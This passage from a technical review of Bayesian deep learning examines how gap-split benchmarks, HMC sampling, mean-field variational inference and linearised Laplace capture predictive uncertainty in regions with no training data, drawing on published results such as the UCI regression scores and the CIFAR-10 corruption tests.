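
Antorán and colleagues compared their own method, the depth uncertainty network, with MC dropout, ensembles of five networks, MFVI and a single ordinary network, which, like MAP, has no weight uncertainty. A depth uncertainty network is a single network with fixed weights that can make a prediction after any of its layers. Training gives each depth a probability, and the disagreement between predictions at different depths serves as the function variance.

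Foong supplied the gap datasets, but almost everything else differed from the 2019 experiments. The hidden layers had 100 units instead of 50, with extra connections that skip layers. For each split, an automatic search chose the learning rate, the momentum, the number of layers (from 1 to 40) and settings specific to each method. For MFVI, these included the prior's standard deviation, which could range from 0.01 to 10. Foong and colleagues had fixed it at 1.

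| Method | Average rank, random splits | Average rank, gap splits | Average log-likelihood, gap splits | The same without naval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFVI | 3.67 | 1.89 | −4.30 | −2.93 |
| Deep ensemble | 2.44 | 2.22 | −2.90 | −2.69 |
| Depth uncertainty network | 2.67 | 3.22 | −4.85 | −3.43 |
| MC dropout | 2.00 | 3.44 | −61.13 | −3.29 |
| Single network | 4.22 | 4.22 | −10.54 | −4.30 |

*Calculated from the published average log-likelihood for each of the nine datasets. Rank 1 is best and rank 5 is worst.*

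MC dropout fell from first place on the random splits to fourth on the gap splits, while MFVI rose from fourth to first. As in 2019, a user who chose the method with the best random-split score would have chosen badly for the gaps, but this time that method was MC dropout. On the naval data, it had the best random-split score of the five methods, 5.43, and by far the worst gap score, −523.86.

### How averaging treats a catastrophe

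MC dropout has the worst average log-likelihood of any method in the gaps, but its average rank is better than the single network's. The naval data cause this difference, because they account for 95% of MC dropout's total loss.

A rank records only the order of the methods. MC dropout came last of five on both the power plant and naval gaps, but it was 0.16 nats behind the single network on the first and 463 nats behind on the second. Average ranks can therefore make a method that is slightly worse on many datasets look less reliable than one that is slightly better on most and much worse on one.

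Averaging the log-likelihoods has the opposite problem, because one dataset, naval, determines the result of the comparison. The size of its contribution depends on how small the noise is in its data. Without naval, MC dropout's average is −3.29, slightly better than the depth uncertainty network's.

The ranks don't completely remove the influence of extreme scores, because Antorán and colleagues averaged over the splits of each dataset before ranking the methods. On the kin8nm gaps, for example, the ensemble's root mean squared error was 1.632 with a standard deviation of 4.418 between splits, while the other methods had errors below 0.1. Kin8nm has eight inputs and therefore eight gap splits, and an error of about 0.07 on seven of them and 12.6 on the eighth would produce those figures. The log-likelihoods fit the same pattern, with about 1.16 on seven splits and −5.6 on one. The ensemble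 finished last on this dataset, probably because of one failed training run, although its usual score would have put it second.

Neither average shows how often or how badly a method fails. Reporting both the typical score and the score on the worst split would show this.

### What a constant error bar would have scored

One can check whether a method's error bars widened in the gaps by asking what it would have scored if they had not. As with the 2019 naval scores, a random-split score L can be converted into an error bar of constant width s. The expected score in the gap is then

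L + ½ − E[e²] / (2s²),

where E[e²] is the mean squared error in the gap. The published tables give the average root mean squared error over the splits and its standard deviation, and squaring and adding these gives approximately E[e²]. For the naval data the results are:

| Method | Random-split score | Implied error bar s | Error in the gap | Gap score if s stays constant | Actual gap score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
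| Single network | 4.82 | 0.0020 | 0.020 ± 0.009 | −58 | −60 |
| MC dropout | 5.43 | 0.0011 | 0.034 ± 0.018 | −651 | −524 |
| MFVI | 3.39 | 0.0082 | 0.033 ± 0.041 | −17 | −15 |
| Depth uncertainty network | 4.25 | 0.0035 | 0.022 ± 0.014 | −24 | −16 |
| Deep ensemble | 5.08 | 0.0015 | 0.018 ± 0.009 | −84 | −5 |

The calculation is rough because it treats averages over different splits as if they described one model. The single network, whose error bars cannot widen in the gap, is a useful check. Its calculated score is close to its actual score.

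MFVI and MC dropout made errors of about the same size in the naval gaps, 0.033 and 0.034. MFVI scored more than 500 nats better because it had fitted the random splits poorly and its error bar was already about eight times as wide as MC dropout's. Underfitting had protected sampled Laplace and full-covariance inference in the same way in 2019. Only the ensemble scored far better than it would have with a constant error bar, which is good evidence that its uncertainty increased in the gap.

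The same calculation reproduces MFVI's gap score to within 0.08 nats on seven of the other eight datasets. On concrete, it gives −3.53 and the actual score was −3.46. MFVI ranked first there, although its errors in the gap (7.5) were larger than MC dropout's (7.1). MFVI's errors on the random splits were already large (5.9), so an error bar suited to them was nearly wide enough for the gap. The exception is energy, where the calculation gives −29 but MFVI scored −9.1. Its error bars may have widened in the gaps, or it may have learned a larger noise level on the splits it fitted badly.

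The one-dimensional tests in the same paper support this reading. On data in three clusters, MFVI and MC dropout gave error bars about as wide between the clusters as at them, while ensembles and depth uncertainty networks were more uncertain between the clusters. The gap splits ranked MFVI above the depth uncertainty network, but a benchmark that measured in-between uncertainty would have ranked it below.

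### When a gap in one feature leaves no gap

When a dataset has many features, removing a slice of the data along one of them may barely increase the distance between the test points and the training data.

In a dataset with 13 independent, normally distributed features, each with a standard deviation of 1, the root mean square distance between a training point and a test point from the middle third of one feature is 5.01 if the training points come from the whole dataset. It is 5.05 if they come only from the outer thirds. The gap increases the distance by only about 1% because the other 12 features contribute most of it. With a single feature, the increase would be 20%. A model whose uncertainty depends on distance in the full input space is therefore unlikely to be much more uncertain about these test points when the training data has the gap. If the features are correlated, the gap increases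 the distance more, because removing the middle of one feature also removes much of the middle of the others.

The relation between the gap and the uncertainty can also be hard to see. Lorsung (2021), in *Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning*, plotted predictions of concrete strength from a model trained with a gap in cement content. The uncertainty clearly rose in the gap when plotted against cement content, but when plotted against water content it rose for some points with no clear pattern.

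Features with few distinct values cause a different problem. The Boston housing data have a column that is 1 for neighbourhoods beside the Charles River and 0 for the rest. Most are 0, so after sorting by this column, the middle third is all zeros. Most of the training points are zeros too, so the "gap" contains a value that is common in the training data. Which of the tied points go into the test set depends only on how the sorting program orders them.

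A constant column is the extreme case. Antorán and colleagues list 16 inputs for the naval data and state that each dataset has as many gap splits as inputs. Other papers give 14, apparently because they leave out the temperature and pressure of the air entering the compressor, which never change in the simulation. Sorting by a constant column can leave the rows in their original order. If that order is random, the result is a random split with a third of the data held out. If the file runs through the simulator's settings in sequence, the test set is a block of consecutive settings, which could be a gap in the target. Published naval averages are fully comparable only if the papers treat these two columns the same way.

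### Which features and datasets to include

Averaging gap-split results over every feature combines gaps where the function is unknown with gaps in irrelevant features, which don't justify more uncertainty.

Thakur, Lorsung and colleagues avoided some of this in *Uncertainty-Aware (UNA) Bases for Deep Bayesian Regression Using Multi-Headed Auxiliary Networks*. They tested six gaps in features related to the target, such as cement content for concrete strength and number of rooms for house prices, instead of using every feature. They also measured the function's standard deviation directly and compared its average inside the gap with its average outside. A positive number in the table means more uncertainty in the gap.

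| Dataset and feature | Gaussian process | Ensemble | MC dropout | MFVI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht, Froude number (relative speed) | +72% | +27% | −52% | −10% |
| Concrete, cement | +76% | +121% | +7% | −18% |
| Concrete, superplasticizer | +119% | +163% | +12% | +11% |
| Boston, number of rooms | −16% | −6% | −16% | −14% |
| Boston, share of lower-status residents | −2% | +19% | −12% | −32% |
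| Boston, pupils per teacher | +18% | +40% | −5% | +20% |

*Change in the function's average standard deviation from outside the gap to inside it. The published formula divides by the uncertainty inside the gap, but some of the paper's values exceed 100%, so the divisor must have been the uncertainty outside.*

The Gaussian process is the reference model. For the gap in the number of rooms, it was 16% less certain outside the gap than inside it, and every other method in the paper was also less certain outside. The points outside the gap include unusually small and large houses, which are rare and probably far from one another, while the houses inside it are ordinary in most other respects. A method that shows no extra uncertainty in this gap has therefore not failed. Choosing a feature that predicts the target does not ensure that the gap is a sparse region, so a reference model is needed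 to check.

MFVI was less uncertain inside the gap than outside it for four of the six features. Its training had clearly failed for three of the six, with errors in the gap 7 to 22 times those of the Gaussian process. It fitted reasonably well for the other three (cement, rooms and lower-status residents), and for all of these it was less uncertain inside the gap.

A method can have a high log-likelihood in a gap without becoming more uncertain there. In the cement gap, MFVI's function uncertainty fell by 18%, yet its log-likelihood of −3.30 was the second highest of the six methods scored, behind the Gaussian process at −3.17. The method that Thakur and colleagues proposed became 56% more uncertain in the gap but scored lower than MFVI, at −3.55. This is direct evidence for what the constant-error-bar calculation suggested about MFVI on concrete.

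The middle of a feature's range can also be easier to predict than the rest. On the yacht data, the Gaussian process was 72% more uncertain in the gap, but its errors were smaller there than outside it, 1.37 against 1.89. The extra uncertainty was reasonable because the model had no data there, but it was not needed to cover the errors.

Daxberger, Nalisnick and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Deep Learning via Subnetwork Inference*, used only three of the UCI datasets (wine, kin8nm and protein). They applied linearised Laplace to part of a network's weights and kept the rest fixed, then measured the log-likelihood as they included more weights. A given network makes the same mean predictions however many weights are included, so including more can only widen the error bars. Wider error bars improve the expected log-likelihood only while the predicted variance is smaller than the mean squared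 error, which is why the choice of dataset matters so much.

Suppose the typical error is 1 and the noise standard deviation is 0.5. Adding a function variance of 0.5 then raises the score by 0.78 nats. If the noise standard deviation is already 1, the same addition lowers the score by 0.04 nats. On datasets like the second, MAP scores best because it adds no function variance, however accurate that variance would be. Leaving such datasets out makes differences between approximations easier to see, but the results then cover only cases where extra uncertainty can improve the score.

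The selection also excludes energy and naval, the two datasets on which the 2019 methods failed badly, so the results cannot show whether the method of Daxberger and colleagues would prevent such failures. They found that full inference in their larger networks generally scored best, except on the wine and protein gaps.

### Settings chosen outside the gap

The validation points come from outside the gap, so choosing settings by validation log-likelihood can remove the uncertainty that the gap split is supposed to test.

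For linearised Laplace, this can happen through the prior precision, the inverse of each weight's prior variance. A high precision keeps the weights close to their MAP values and makes the function variance small everywhere. Daxberger and colleagues tried precisions from 0.0001 to 1,000 and kept the one with the best log-likelihood on 15% of the training data. If the learned noise already covers the errors at those points, a high precision can score best, and the error bars will stay narrow in the gap too. This would look like a failure of the approximation, even though the tuning caused it.

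Thakur and colleagues demonstrated the same problem on a cubic function with no data in the middle. They fitted two NeuralLinear models, one with strong regularisation (a large penalty on the network's weights) and one with none. The unregularised model was uncertain in the gap, but the regularised one was almost as confident there as at the data. The two models had nearly equal log-likelihoods on test points from outside the gap, with the regularised model slightly ahead, so choosing between them by validation could have led to the wrong one. Removing the penalty did not reliably fix the problem, because the unregularised model's uncertainty varied between random starts.

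To select settings for their own method, they kept the models in the top 10% by validation log-likelihood, then chose the one whose possible functions differed most from one another. This uses no data from the gap, but it favors functions that disagree away from the data.

Antorán and colleagues used the last 15% of the stored training set for validation instead of a random sample. This makes no difference if the rows are in no particular order. But if they are still sorted by the gap feature, the validation points are the training points with the highest values of that feature, and tuning would favor models that extrapolate well to high values.

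### Log-likelihood, coverage and the true posterior

Researchers have used gap scores as evidence for several different claims. A high log-likelihood in the gap can support the claim that a method predicts well there, that its intervals have the stated coverage, that its uncertainty increases where data are scarce, or that it approximates the posterior accurately. These properties often occur together, but none guarantees the others.

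Thakur and colleagues criticised Ober and Rasmussen for treating NeuralLinear models' high gap scores as a sign that the models could distinguish sparse regions from dense ones. They drew on *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference*, in which Yao, Pan and colleagues (2019) argued that log-likelihood measures how well the predicted uncertainty matches the variation in the observed data, not how well it indicates a lack of data. Testing inside the gap only partly answers this objection, because the score reflects the errors made there but doesn't show whether the error bars are wider than elsewhere. Comparing the function variance inside and outside the gap shows whether the model is more uncertain where it has no data.

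Antorán and colleagues measured coverage separately, using the tail calibration error. Ideally, 10% of targets fall below a prediction's 10th percentile and 10% above its 90th. The error is the average departure from that share, with more weight on the fuller tail. On the random splits for the concrete dataset, the five methods had errors between 0.036 and 0.067. In the gaps, MFVI stayed at 0.052 while MC dropout rose to 0.280. MFVI's intervals in these gaps were therefore close to their stated coverage, even though it needed almost no increase in uncertainty to get its score there.

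No method had useful intervals on the naval gaps. The ensemble had the lowest tail calibration error, 0.560, which implies that, on average, at least about two thirds of the targets fell into a single tail. Its central 80% intervals therefore contained at most about a third of the targets. MFVI did slightly worse, at 0.585. Ranking first or second among five methods doesn't show that a method's error bars are good enough to use.

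In a test on 2 million flight delays, MFVI had good coverage, with the lowest tail calibration error (0.068), but it also had the largest prediction errors and the lowest log-likelihood (−5.02, against −4.95 for the best three methods).

The accuracy of the approximate posterior is hardest to judge from a gap score. Suppose the exact posterior predicts a target in the gap with a standard deviation of 1, and an overconfident approximation predicts the same mean with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the target is 0.2 from the mean, the approximation scores 1.1 nats better. If the target is 1 away, the exact posterior scores 10.4 nats better. When the model is correct, the approximation scores better on about 29% of targets, even though its standard deviation is one fifth of the correct value. The exact posterior scores better on average, but only when the average is taken over many different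 functions.

Errors at neighbouring points in a gap tend to be similar, so a gap with thousands of test points may provide little more information than a few independent draws. Each gap in the protein data has about 15,000 test points, but there are only nine gaps, all in the same function. An overconfident method can do well on all of them if the function happens to be smooth in the middle. If the prior or the noise model is wrong, even the exact posterior can score worse than a poor approximation to it. Gap scores therefore cannot replace the comparisons with HMC on toy data.

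### Blocked cross-validation for spatial data

Random splits have the same fault when used with maps and field measurements. Two soil samples taken a few metres apart are usually similar, so a random test set mostly contains points with a near-duplicate in the training set. The measured error is therefore lower than the error to expect in an area without samples.

Their usual method is blocked cross-validation, which divides the map into blocks, holds out one at a time, trains on the rest and averages the errors. Some versions also discard the training points in a strip around the test block, so that the model cannot rely on neighbours just across the border.

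The method addresses several of the problems above. A block covers a region in all the spatial coordinates at once, so it leaves part of the map without training data. Its size can match the distance over which measurements are correlated, or the distance at which users will need predictions, whereas a gap split always holds out a third of the data. Every point is also tested once, while gap splits never test the outer thirds of a feature, where the model would have to extrapolate.

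Blocks larger than the gaps users will meet make a model look worse than it is, and blocks at the edge of the map mix extrapolation with in-between prediction. Blocks also need coordinates in which distance is meaningful, such as place or time, which most UCI datasets lack. The flight data have a time coordinate, and Antorán and colleagues trained on the earlier flights and tested on the next 100,000, which form a single block in time. That block comes after all the training data, so it measures how well a model extrapolates into the future, not how well it predicts in a gap between observed periods.

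## From 2021: whether accurate sampling gives calibrated predictions in gaps

Accurate sampling avoids the independence assumption that made MFVI overconfident between clusters, but it does not guarantee calibrated error bars in a gap. HMC's error bars depend on the network, prior and noise model the user chose, and any of these can be wrong. Large HMC runs since 2021 have done very well on test data that resembled the training data and surprisingly badly on some altered data. Direct evidence from gap splits is scarce. The one clear test of HMC used narrow gaps and, on two of its three datasets, a modified posterior.

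### How HMC draws weights

HMC treats the weights θ as the position of a particle and gives the particle a random momentum v. The particle's total energy is

H(θ, v) = −log p(θ | D) + ½|v|².

Each new draw takes three steps:

1. Draw every component of v from a standard normal distribution.
2. Follow the particle's motion for a time τ, in small steps of size Δ called leapfrog steps. Each step uses the gradient of the log posterior.
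3. Accept the end point with probability min(1, exp(H_start − H_end)). Otherwise, keep the old weights and count them again.

If HMC simulated the motion exactly, the energy would stay constant and every end point would be accepted. The finite steps introduce small errors, which the accept-or-reject rule corrects. A long trajectory takes the particle far from its starting point, so successive draws are less similar.

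Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, recommended τ = πα/2, where α is the prior standard deviation of a weight. If the posterior of a weight were the same as its prior, its position after time t would be

θ cos(t/α) + αv sin(t/α).

At t = πα/2 this equals αv, a new draw from the prior that doesn't depend on the old weight. Real posteriors differ from the prior, but Izmailov and colleagues argued that in large networks the prior largely determines the posterior's scale.

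HMC takes a lot of computation because every leapfrog step needs a gradient over the whole training set. For a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the prior variance was 1/5 and the step size 0.00001, so one draw took 70,248 steps. Izmailov and colleagues ran three chains (sequences of draws from different starting points), discarded the first 50 draws of each and kept the next 240. This required about 61 million passes through the data, which they spread over 512 of Google's machine-learning chips. Larger steps reduce the computation, but HMC then rejects more proposals. Making the steps fifty times as large lowered the average acceptance probability from 72.2% to 12.5%.

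Stochastic-gradient samplers save computation by estimating each gradient from a small batch of data, and they usually leave out the accept-or-reject step. Both shortcuts keep the draws from following the posterior exactly.

### Judging convergence by predictions

Nobody can prove that a finite chain has explored the whole posterior, so researchers compare chains with one another. The usual diagnostic, R̂, compares the variance of a quantity across the pooled chains to its average variance within a single chain. A value near 1 means the chains give similar results for that quantity.

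Comparing weights can falsely indicate a convergence problem. Suppose that two hidden units have output weights near 1 and 3 in one chain and near 3 and 1 in another, with their input weights swapped too. Both chains describe the same functions, but R̂ for these weights is large. Prediction depends on the network's outputs, so one can compute R̂ for those instead, which is called checking convergence in function space.

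Izmailov and colleagues found that their sampling chains agreed much better on predictions than on weights. R̂ was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on a set of film reviews, but it was very large for some individual weights.

These checks used ordinary test data, and chains that agree on such data can still disagree on other data. Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the published CIFAR-10 draws in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* All three chains predicted the same class for 90% of the ordinary test images, but for fewer than 60% under some kinds of image corruption. Accuracy differed between chains by up to 8% on some corruptions. To estimate how much of this variation came from having few draws, they resampled the draws of a single chain, and the resampled versions agreed on more than 94% of images throughout.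 The difference is large, although resampling treats successive draws as independent and so probably understates the variation.

The same problem could arise in a gap split. Every function a chain visits must fit the data outside the gap, so the chains may agree there while each explores only some of the functions possible inside the gap. A convergence check should therefore include inputs from the gap.

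### HMC on familiar and corrupted data

Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC on five of the UCI datasets, including energy and naval, the two on which MFVI had failed in the gaps. They used networks with one hidden layer of 50 units and 20 random splits, each with 10% of the data held out. HMC matched or beat every other method in log-likelihood, often by a wide margin, but random splits don't show how its error bars would behave in a gap. The networks also had a second output for the noise level. Training controls this output only where there are data, so such a model can misjudge the noise in a gap too.

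They tested unfamiliar inputs only for classification. The corrupted images are CIFAR-10 test photographs with added noise, blur and similar changes at five intensities.

| Method | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, corrupted images | Agreement with HMC, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | 86.0% |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC, cyclical learning rate | 89.6% | 76.4% | 80.9% |
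| Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics | 89.3% | 78.8% | 78.0% |
| Deep ensemble | 88.5% | 77.0% | 79.3% |
| MFVI | 86.5% | 75.4% | 75.5% |
| Single network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 72.0% |

*Agreement is the share of images for which a method and HMC predict the same class. For HMC itself, it compares one chain with the other two.*

In this test, a closer match to the posterior did not mean better predictions on unfamiliar inputs. HMC had the joint highest accuracy on ordinary images but the lowest on corrupted ones. MFVI's predictions were further from HMC's than those of any other Bayesian method in the table, yet its accuracy on corrupted images was 4.5 percentage points higher than HMC's.

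HMC's uncertainty was still informative. Izmailov and colleagues used the confidence of each prediction to separate CIFAR-10 images, the kind the models were trained on, from photographs of house numbers. In pairs with one image of each kind, HMC gave the CIFAR-10 image higher confidence 88% of the time, and a deep ensemble did so 85% of the time. A model's confidence can therefore separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs fairly well even when its predictions on the unfamiliar ones are poor.

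### Weights that the data leave at the prior

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, traced HMC's poor results to linear dependencies in the training inputs. (Covariate shift means that the inputs have a different distribution at test time, while the relation between inputs and targets stays the same.)

The simplest case is a feature that is zero in every training example, such as a corner pixel in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on a black background. The weights on that pixel never affect the fit, so their posterior is the same as their prior. If noise makes the pixel non-zero at test time, each network drawn from the posterior multiplies it by a random weight and passes the result to the next layer. A MAP network avoids this because its penalty on large weights sets these weights to zero.

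The same holds for any exact linear relation between features, such as one feature always being twice another. With independent Gaussian priors of equal variance, the data give no information about one combination of each hidden unit's weights and bias. HMC samples this combination from the prior, whereas MAP sets it to zero. This difference affects predictions only if a test input breaks the relation.

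Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues checked this on MNIST. Along directions in which the training images hardly varied, the HMC weights closely followed the prior and the MAP weights were near zero. Adding noise along the 50 least variable directions lowered HMC's accuracy but hardly affected MAP's. All three methods scored about 98% on clean images, but with random noise on every pixel, accuracy fell to 43.2% for HMC, 62.5% for MFVI and 70.6% for MAP.

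Small training sets leave more directions undetermined. With 50 training images, HMC classified 53.4% of test images correctly, compared with 66.4% for MAP. With 1,000, both classified about 90% correctly.

The log-likelihood and calibration error results were less one-sided than the accuracy results. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, HMC did better than MAP on average on both measures. But it did worse than MAP on some of the strongest corruptions, and far worse than deep ensembles when the corruption was heavy.

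### An example with two equal features

One example is a linear model, f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with a standard normal prior on each weight. The training set has 100 observations at (1, 1), with an average target of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1. These data fix the sum w₁ + w₂ near 1 but do not constrain the difference w₁ − w₂, which keeps its prior variance of 2.

Now predict at (3, −1), where the features are no longer equal. The output is

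3w₁ − w₂ = (w₁ + w₂) + 2(w₁ − w₂),

so its mean is 1 and its variance is about 4 × 2 = 8, a standard deviation of 2.83. MAP sets both weights to about 0.5 and also predicts 1, but with an error bar of only 0.1.

Which prediction is better depends on why the features differ:

- **The difference is irrelevant noise.** Suppose both features measure the same quantity, and errors of +2 and −2 have crept in. The target is still 1, and MAP scores 3.3 nats better because its error bar is narrower.
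- **The target depends on the first feature alone.** The target is then 3, twenty of MAP's standard deviations away, and exact inference scores 196 nats better.

The wide error bar therefore helps a lot when the broken relation matters to the prediction, and is only a minor drawback otherwise. Image corruption mostly breaks relations that don't matter, because noise in the corner of a picture doesn't change the digit.

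In this linear model, the exact posterior widens the error bar without moving the mean. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues proved that this holds for Bayesian linear regression in general. With nonlinear units, the mean can move as well. If the output is relu(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) and the data are the same, the mean prediction at (3, −1) rises to 1.70, with a standard deviation of 1.98, while MAP still predicts 1. In regression, the wider error bar largely covers an unwanted shift of this size. In classification, the random weights can change which class is most probable.

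MFVI mostly avoids the problem because it assumes the weights are independent. In the linear example, it gives each weight a standard deviation of about 0.01, since changing either weight alone would spoil the fit at (1, 1). Its function standard deviation at (3, −1) is therefore 0.03, about 90 times smaller than the exact value. A Gaussian with correlated weights would behave like the exact posterior here. Assuming independence removes harmful noise in predictions on corrupted images, but it also removes useful uncertainty between clusters.

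### Whether the argument applies to gap splits

The argument in its exact form cannot apply to points strictly between training points. If a linear relation holds at every training input, it also holds at every weighted average of those inputs, so only a test point outside the region covered by these averages can violate it.

This can happen in a gap when the features are related by a curve. Suppose the inputs are a ship's speed and the square of its speed, and the training data contain only 9 and 21 knots. Both points satisfy

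speed² = 30 × speed − 189.

This relation gives 261 at 15 knots, but the true square is 225, so a test point at that speed doesn't satisfy the relation. The networks sampled by HMC would multiply the difference by weights that the data don't determine.

The naval data are a less extreme case. Their gap split by speed leaves six training speeds, which do not all satisfy this relation, so the data constrain the weights in that direction. The exact relations known from the dataset's construction, such as the one between speed and lever position, also hold in the gap.

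A nearly exact relation between inputs could still leave some weights close to the prior, but the naval data have so little noise that the relation would have to be extremely close to exact. In a linear model with standard normal priors, the data constrain the weights along a direction more than the prior does once the inputs' standard deviation along it exceeds σ/√N. If the target is the compressor coefficient, MFVI's score on random splits implies a noise level of about 0.04 after scaling. With the split's 7,956 training points, the threshold is then about 0.0005, so even slight variation in the inputs would be enough to determine the weights. This calculation is only a rough guide because it ignores the network's nonlinearity.

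The covariate-shift argument therefore probably gives no reason to expect HMC to do worse than MAP on the naval gaps. MAP's errors there were already about 40 times its error bars, so more function variance would most likely have improved its score. This is an inference from how the dataset was made. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues tested only images, and no HMC scores on the naval gap splits have been found.

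### Samplers on gap splits

Sharma and colleagues studied how many of a Bayesian neural network's weights need to be sampled, using gap versions of the yacht, Boston and energy data. Their networks had two hidden layers of 50 units. They first trained a MAP network, then sampled the largest weights with HMC and kept the others at their MAP values. They repeated this with more and more weights until they sampled all of them. They combined 600 HMC draws from eight chains.

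As Sharma and colleagues sampled more of the weights, performance on random splits improved and then levelled off, while performance on gap splits improved at first and then got worse. Sampling some of the weights therefore gave better predictions in the gaps than sampling all of them. They called the full network's performance underwhelming and related it to HMC's poor results on corrupted images. They presented the scores only as a graph.

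The test held out the central 10% of the points, while the 2019 gap splits held out the middle third. For a normally distributed feature, that makes the gap 0.25 standard deviations wide instead of 0.86. This limits the conclusion, because a narrow gap may need little extra uncertainty, and sampling more weights can then lower the score even if the sampling is accurate.

They also changed the posterior for every dataset except Boston. They multiplied the log-likelihood by 6 for yacht and by 8 for energy, which has the same effect as counting every observation six or eight times. The 277 yacht training points then count as about 1,660, and the error bars generally become narrower. They chose the multipliers by validation likelihood, so if the validation points came from outside the gap, the tuning didn't test the uncertainty inside it.

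Newer samplers are designed to require less computation and be more reliable. Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025), in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, combined strategies from ordinary optimisation with a sampler that moves the particle at a constant speed while randomly changing its direction. They designed the method to have a more predictable running time and to be easier to divide among processors. *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026) extends the method to gradients from small batches, and describes ensembles of chains started from trained networks as state of the art for uncertainty in Bayesian networks.

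Starting the chains from trained networks saves time, but short chains may stay near their starting points. The ensemble then weights every chain equally, even if some regions have much higher posterior probability than others. No gap-split results have been found for these ensembles or for stochastic-gradient samplers.

### Exact inference under the wrong prior

An approximation is faithful if it reproduces the predictions of the exact posterior. A faithful approximation is calibrated when the model is right. If we repeatedly draw a function from the prior, generate data from it and compute the exact posterior, 90% intervals contain 90% of the targets on average, even in a gap. This is not guaranteed for a real function unlike those that are likely under the prior.

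A Gaussian process shows how badly calibrated predictions in a gap can be even when the posterior is exact. Suppose a function has a prior variance of 1 and its values at x = −1 and x = 1 are known exactly. The correlation between its values at two points a distance r apart is exp(−r²/(2ℓ²)), where a larger length scale ℓ means a smoother function. The true functions have ℓ = 1, but the model assumes ℓ = 3.

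At x = 0, the model's predictive standard deviation is 0.08, but its typical error is 0.59, and its 90% intervals contain only 17% of the true values. With the correct length scale, the standard deviation would have been 0.59 and the intervals would have been calibrated. The mean predictions are almost equally accurate with either length scale, so the wrong prior mainly affects the uncertainty estimates.

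Good results on familiar data do not show that the prior is suitable for a gap. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues found that HMC's performance on ordinary test data changed little over a wide range of prior variances. In the two-feature example, reducing the prior standard deviation from 1 to 0.1 barely changes the prediction at (1, 1) but cuts the function's standard deviation at (3, −1) from 2.83 to 0.28.

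In his thesis, *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, Farquhar argued for judging approximations by how useful their predictions are in cross-validation rather than by how closely they follow Bayesian doctrine. For a user who needs predictions in gaps, that means holding out whole gaps, as blocked cross-validation does. Comparing a faster method with HMC still helps find the cause of a failure. If converged HMC also has poor coverage in the held-out gaps, the prior, the network or the noise model needs to change. If HMC is calibrated and the faster method is not, the approximation is the cause.

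## 2019 to 2026: linearisation, last-layer inference and function priors

Researchers have tried to restore uncertainty in gaps by changing either the approximation or the prior. Linearised Laplace and last-layer regression keep the correlations between weights that MFVI drops. Distance-aware and random Fourier priors instead change the model's prior assumptions about the function. All of these methods depend on the model treating a point in the gap as far from the training data, but they measure that distance differently.

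### How linearised Laplace gets its error bars

Linearised Laplace replaces the trained network with its first-order expansion around the MAP weights θ_MAP:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ_MAP) + g(x)ᵀ(θ − θ_MAP),

where g(x) is again the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. This model is linear in the weights, so with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior its posterior is exactly Gaussian. Each observation at xₙ adds the matrix g(xₙ)g(xₙ)ᵀ/σ² to the inverse covariance. The prior adds a diagonal matrix P, which contains one over the prior variance of each weight. The covariance Σ is therefore

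Σ = [P + (g(x₁)g(x₁)ᵀ + … + g(x_N)g(x_N)ᵀ)/σ²]⁻¹,

and the function variance at x is g(x)ᵀ Σ g(x). Foong and colleagues printed a minus sign in front of this inverse in 2019. It must be a misprint, because it would make every variance negative, and Daxberger and colleagues give the formula without it.

The network with two kinks from the discussion of independent weights shows how the variance rises in a gap. Its output is 0.5 relu(x + 0.5) + 0.5 relu(x − 0.5), and it has seven weights and biases, counting an output bias of zero. Suppose training ended at this function, every weight has a prior variance of 1, and there are 100 observations at each of x = −1 and x = 1, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. The table compares the function's standard deviation under the full Σ with its standard deviation when only the diagonal of Σ⁻¹ is kept, which treats the weights as independent.

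| x | Correlated weights | Independent weights |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (data) | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| Just left of −0.5 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| Just right of −0.5 | 0.56 | 0.013 |
| 0 | 0.46 | 0.013 |
| Just left of 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.015 |
| Just right of 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.019 |
| 1 (data) | 0.01 | 0.025 |

The data fix only two combinations of the seven weights, one for each cluster. The other five combinations keep their prior variance, and the output at x = 0 depends partly on them. A posterior approximation that treats the weights as independent cannot keep this uncertainty without fitting the data poorly.

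The prior covariance between the outputs at x and x′ is g(x)ᵀ P⁻¹ g(x′). Linearised Laplace therefore treats two inputs as close if the trained network has similar gradients at both, whatever their distance in the input space. To the left of −0.5 both hidden units are off, so the gradient is the same everywhere in that region, and the model's uncertainty is the same at −0.51 as at the data.

The same example shows why ReLU makes the error bars jump. When a unit switches on, the gradient with respect to its bias jumps from zero to the size of its output weight, and the error bar here jumps from 0.01 to 0.56. In the real network, a small change in the bias moves the kink, but the linearised network fixes every kink at its trained position. Tanh has a smooth gradient, so its error bars don't jump. With many ReLU units, each jump is usually smaller. Daxberger and colleagues used ReLU in their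 regression networks.

Linearised Laplace keeps the MAP network's predictions, so it loses no accuracy on random splits, where its 2019 log-likelihoods were among the best. But it needs the gradient at every training point and the inverse of a matrix with one row per weight, and computing that inverse takes time proportional to the cube of the number of weights.

### Why sampling from the same Gaussian fits badly

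Sampled Laplace uses the same Gaussian but puts the sampled weights into the original network. It did much worse than linearised Laplace, which surprised Foong and colleagues because linearising adds a further approximation. On the random splits of the yacht data, for instance, sampled Laplace with one hidden layer scored −3.75, compared with −1.01 for linearised Laplace.

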